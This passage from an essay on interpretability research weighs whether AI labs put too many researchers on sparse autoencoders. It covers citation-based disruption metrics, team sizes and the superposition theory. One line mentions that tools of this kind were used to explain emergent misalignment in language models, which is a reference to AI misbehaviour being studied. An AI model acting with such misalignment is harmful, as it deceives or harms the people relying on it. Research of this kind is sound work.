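The measure has since drawn much criticism. A paper with a long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of its references as well, which pushes $D$ towards zero or below whether or not the paper is original. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025), Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argued that this distorts comparisons over time. They also reanalyzed the relationship between team size and $D$ and found that overall it was very small in absolute terms, though percentiles can make small differences look large. The relationship turned from negative to positive at eight or more authors.

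Most of the labs' main papers had between 6 and 27 authors. If Petersen and colleagues are right, Wu, Wang and Evans's finding may not apply to teams of that size. Wu, Wang and Evans also counted authors per paper, not people per department. A lab team of 18 can run six projects with three people each, or put everyone on one.

Parts of the history of SAEs fit the original theory fairly well. Small groups outside the labs tried them first, and then Anthropic developed them at scale. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders both started with people on fellowships, and OpenAI's sparse-weight paper had six authors. Circuit tracing is a counterexample, because it was a substantially new method and its paper had 27 authors. These are too few cases to settle whether the theory is right.

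### The case for concentrating

There was a good scientific reason to put so many people on one problem. In the Anthropic updates for July 2024, Chris Olah argued that superposition had blocked work on almost everything downstream of it. The remaining problems did not block each other in the same way, so researchers could work on them in parallel. On this view, a team should focus on the bottleneck first and spread out once it is past it. Anthropic partly did this with its 2025 posts on attention, interference between features, the geometry of a counting task and introspection, although many of them still used features from a dictionary.

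Some things about SAEs only became clear at scale. Nobody could have known from a one-layer model whether the method would work on Claude 3 Sonnet, or that the error on GPT-4 would level off. Olah suggested that very rare features might be like dark matter, making up most of a model's knowledge but effectively impossible for dictionary learning to find without a large gain in efficiency. He was working from about 13 million features when he wrote this. With a small dictionary, it would have been natural to assume that a bigger one would find the rest.

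The negative results also depended on good SAEs. If Google DeepMind had compared probes with a few badly trained dictionaries, defenders of the method could have blamed the training. The comparison was convincing because the team had spent a year learning to train SAEs well. Part of the money spent on Gemma Scope therefore helped produce credible evidence for doing less SAE work.

People also kept finding uses for the tools. OpenAI used them to explain emergent misalignment, and Anthropic used them to check a finding in its Opus 4.6 audit. In June 2026 Anthropic published a Fellows project on SAEs that work with activations averaged over a whole conversation turn.

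These arguments justify building large SAEs more than they justify the number of people who worked on them. Three labs published major dictionaries within about ten weeks in 2024. Anthropic published first, and its dictionary had already shown that the method worked on a commercial model.

Tom Henighan, who led the Sonnet project, had considered that the theory of superposition might be wrong. In Anthropic's April 2024 update he compared it with caloric, the invisible fluid that scientists once thought was heat. Caloric doesn't exist, but Sadi Carnot used the theory to work out principles of heat engines that physicists still accept. Henighan thought that superposition might likewise be "correct enough" to produce safety gains and real understanding, even if someone later disproved it. He may well be right, but Carnot did that work more or less alone, so his example is a much better argument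 for letting some people pursue a doubtful theory than for having most of a field do it.
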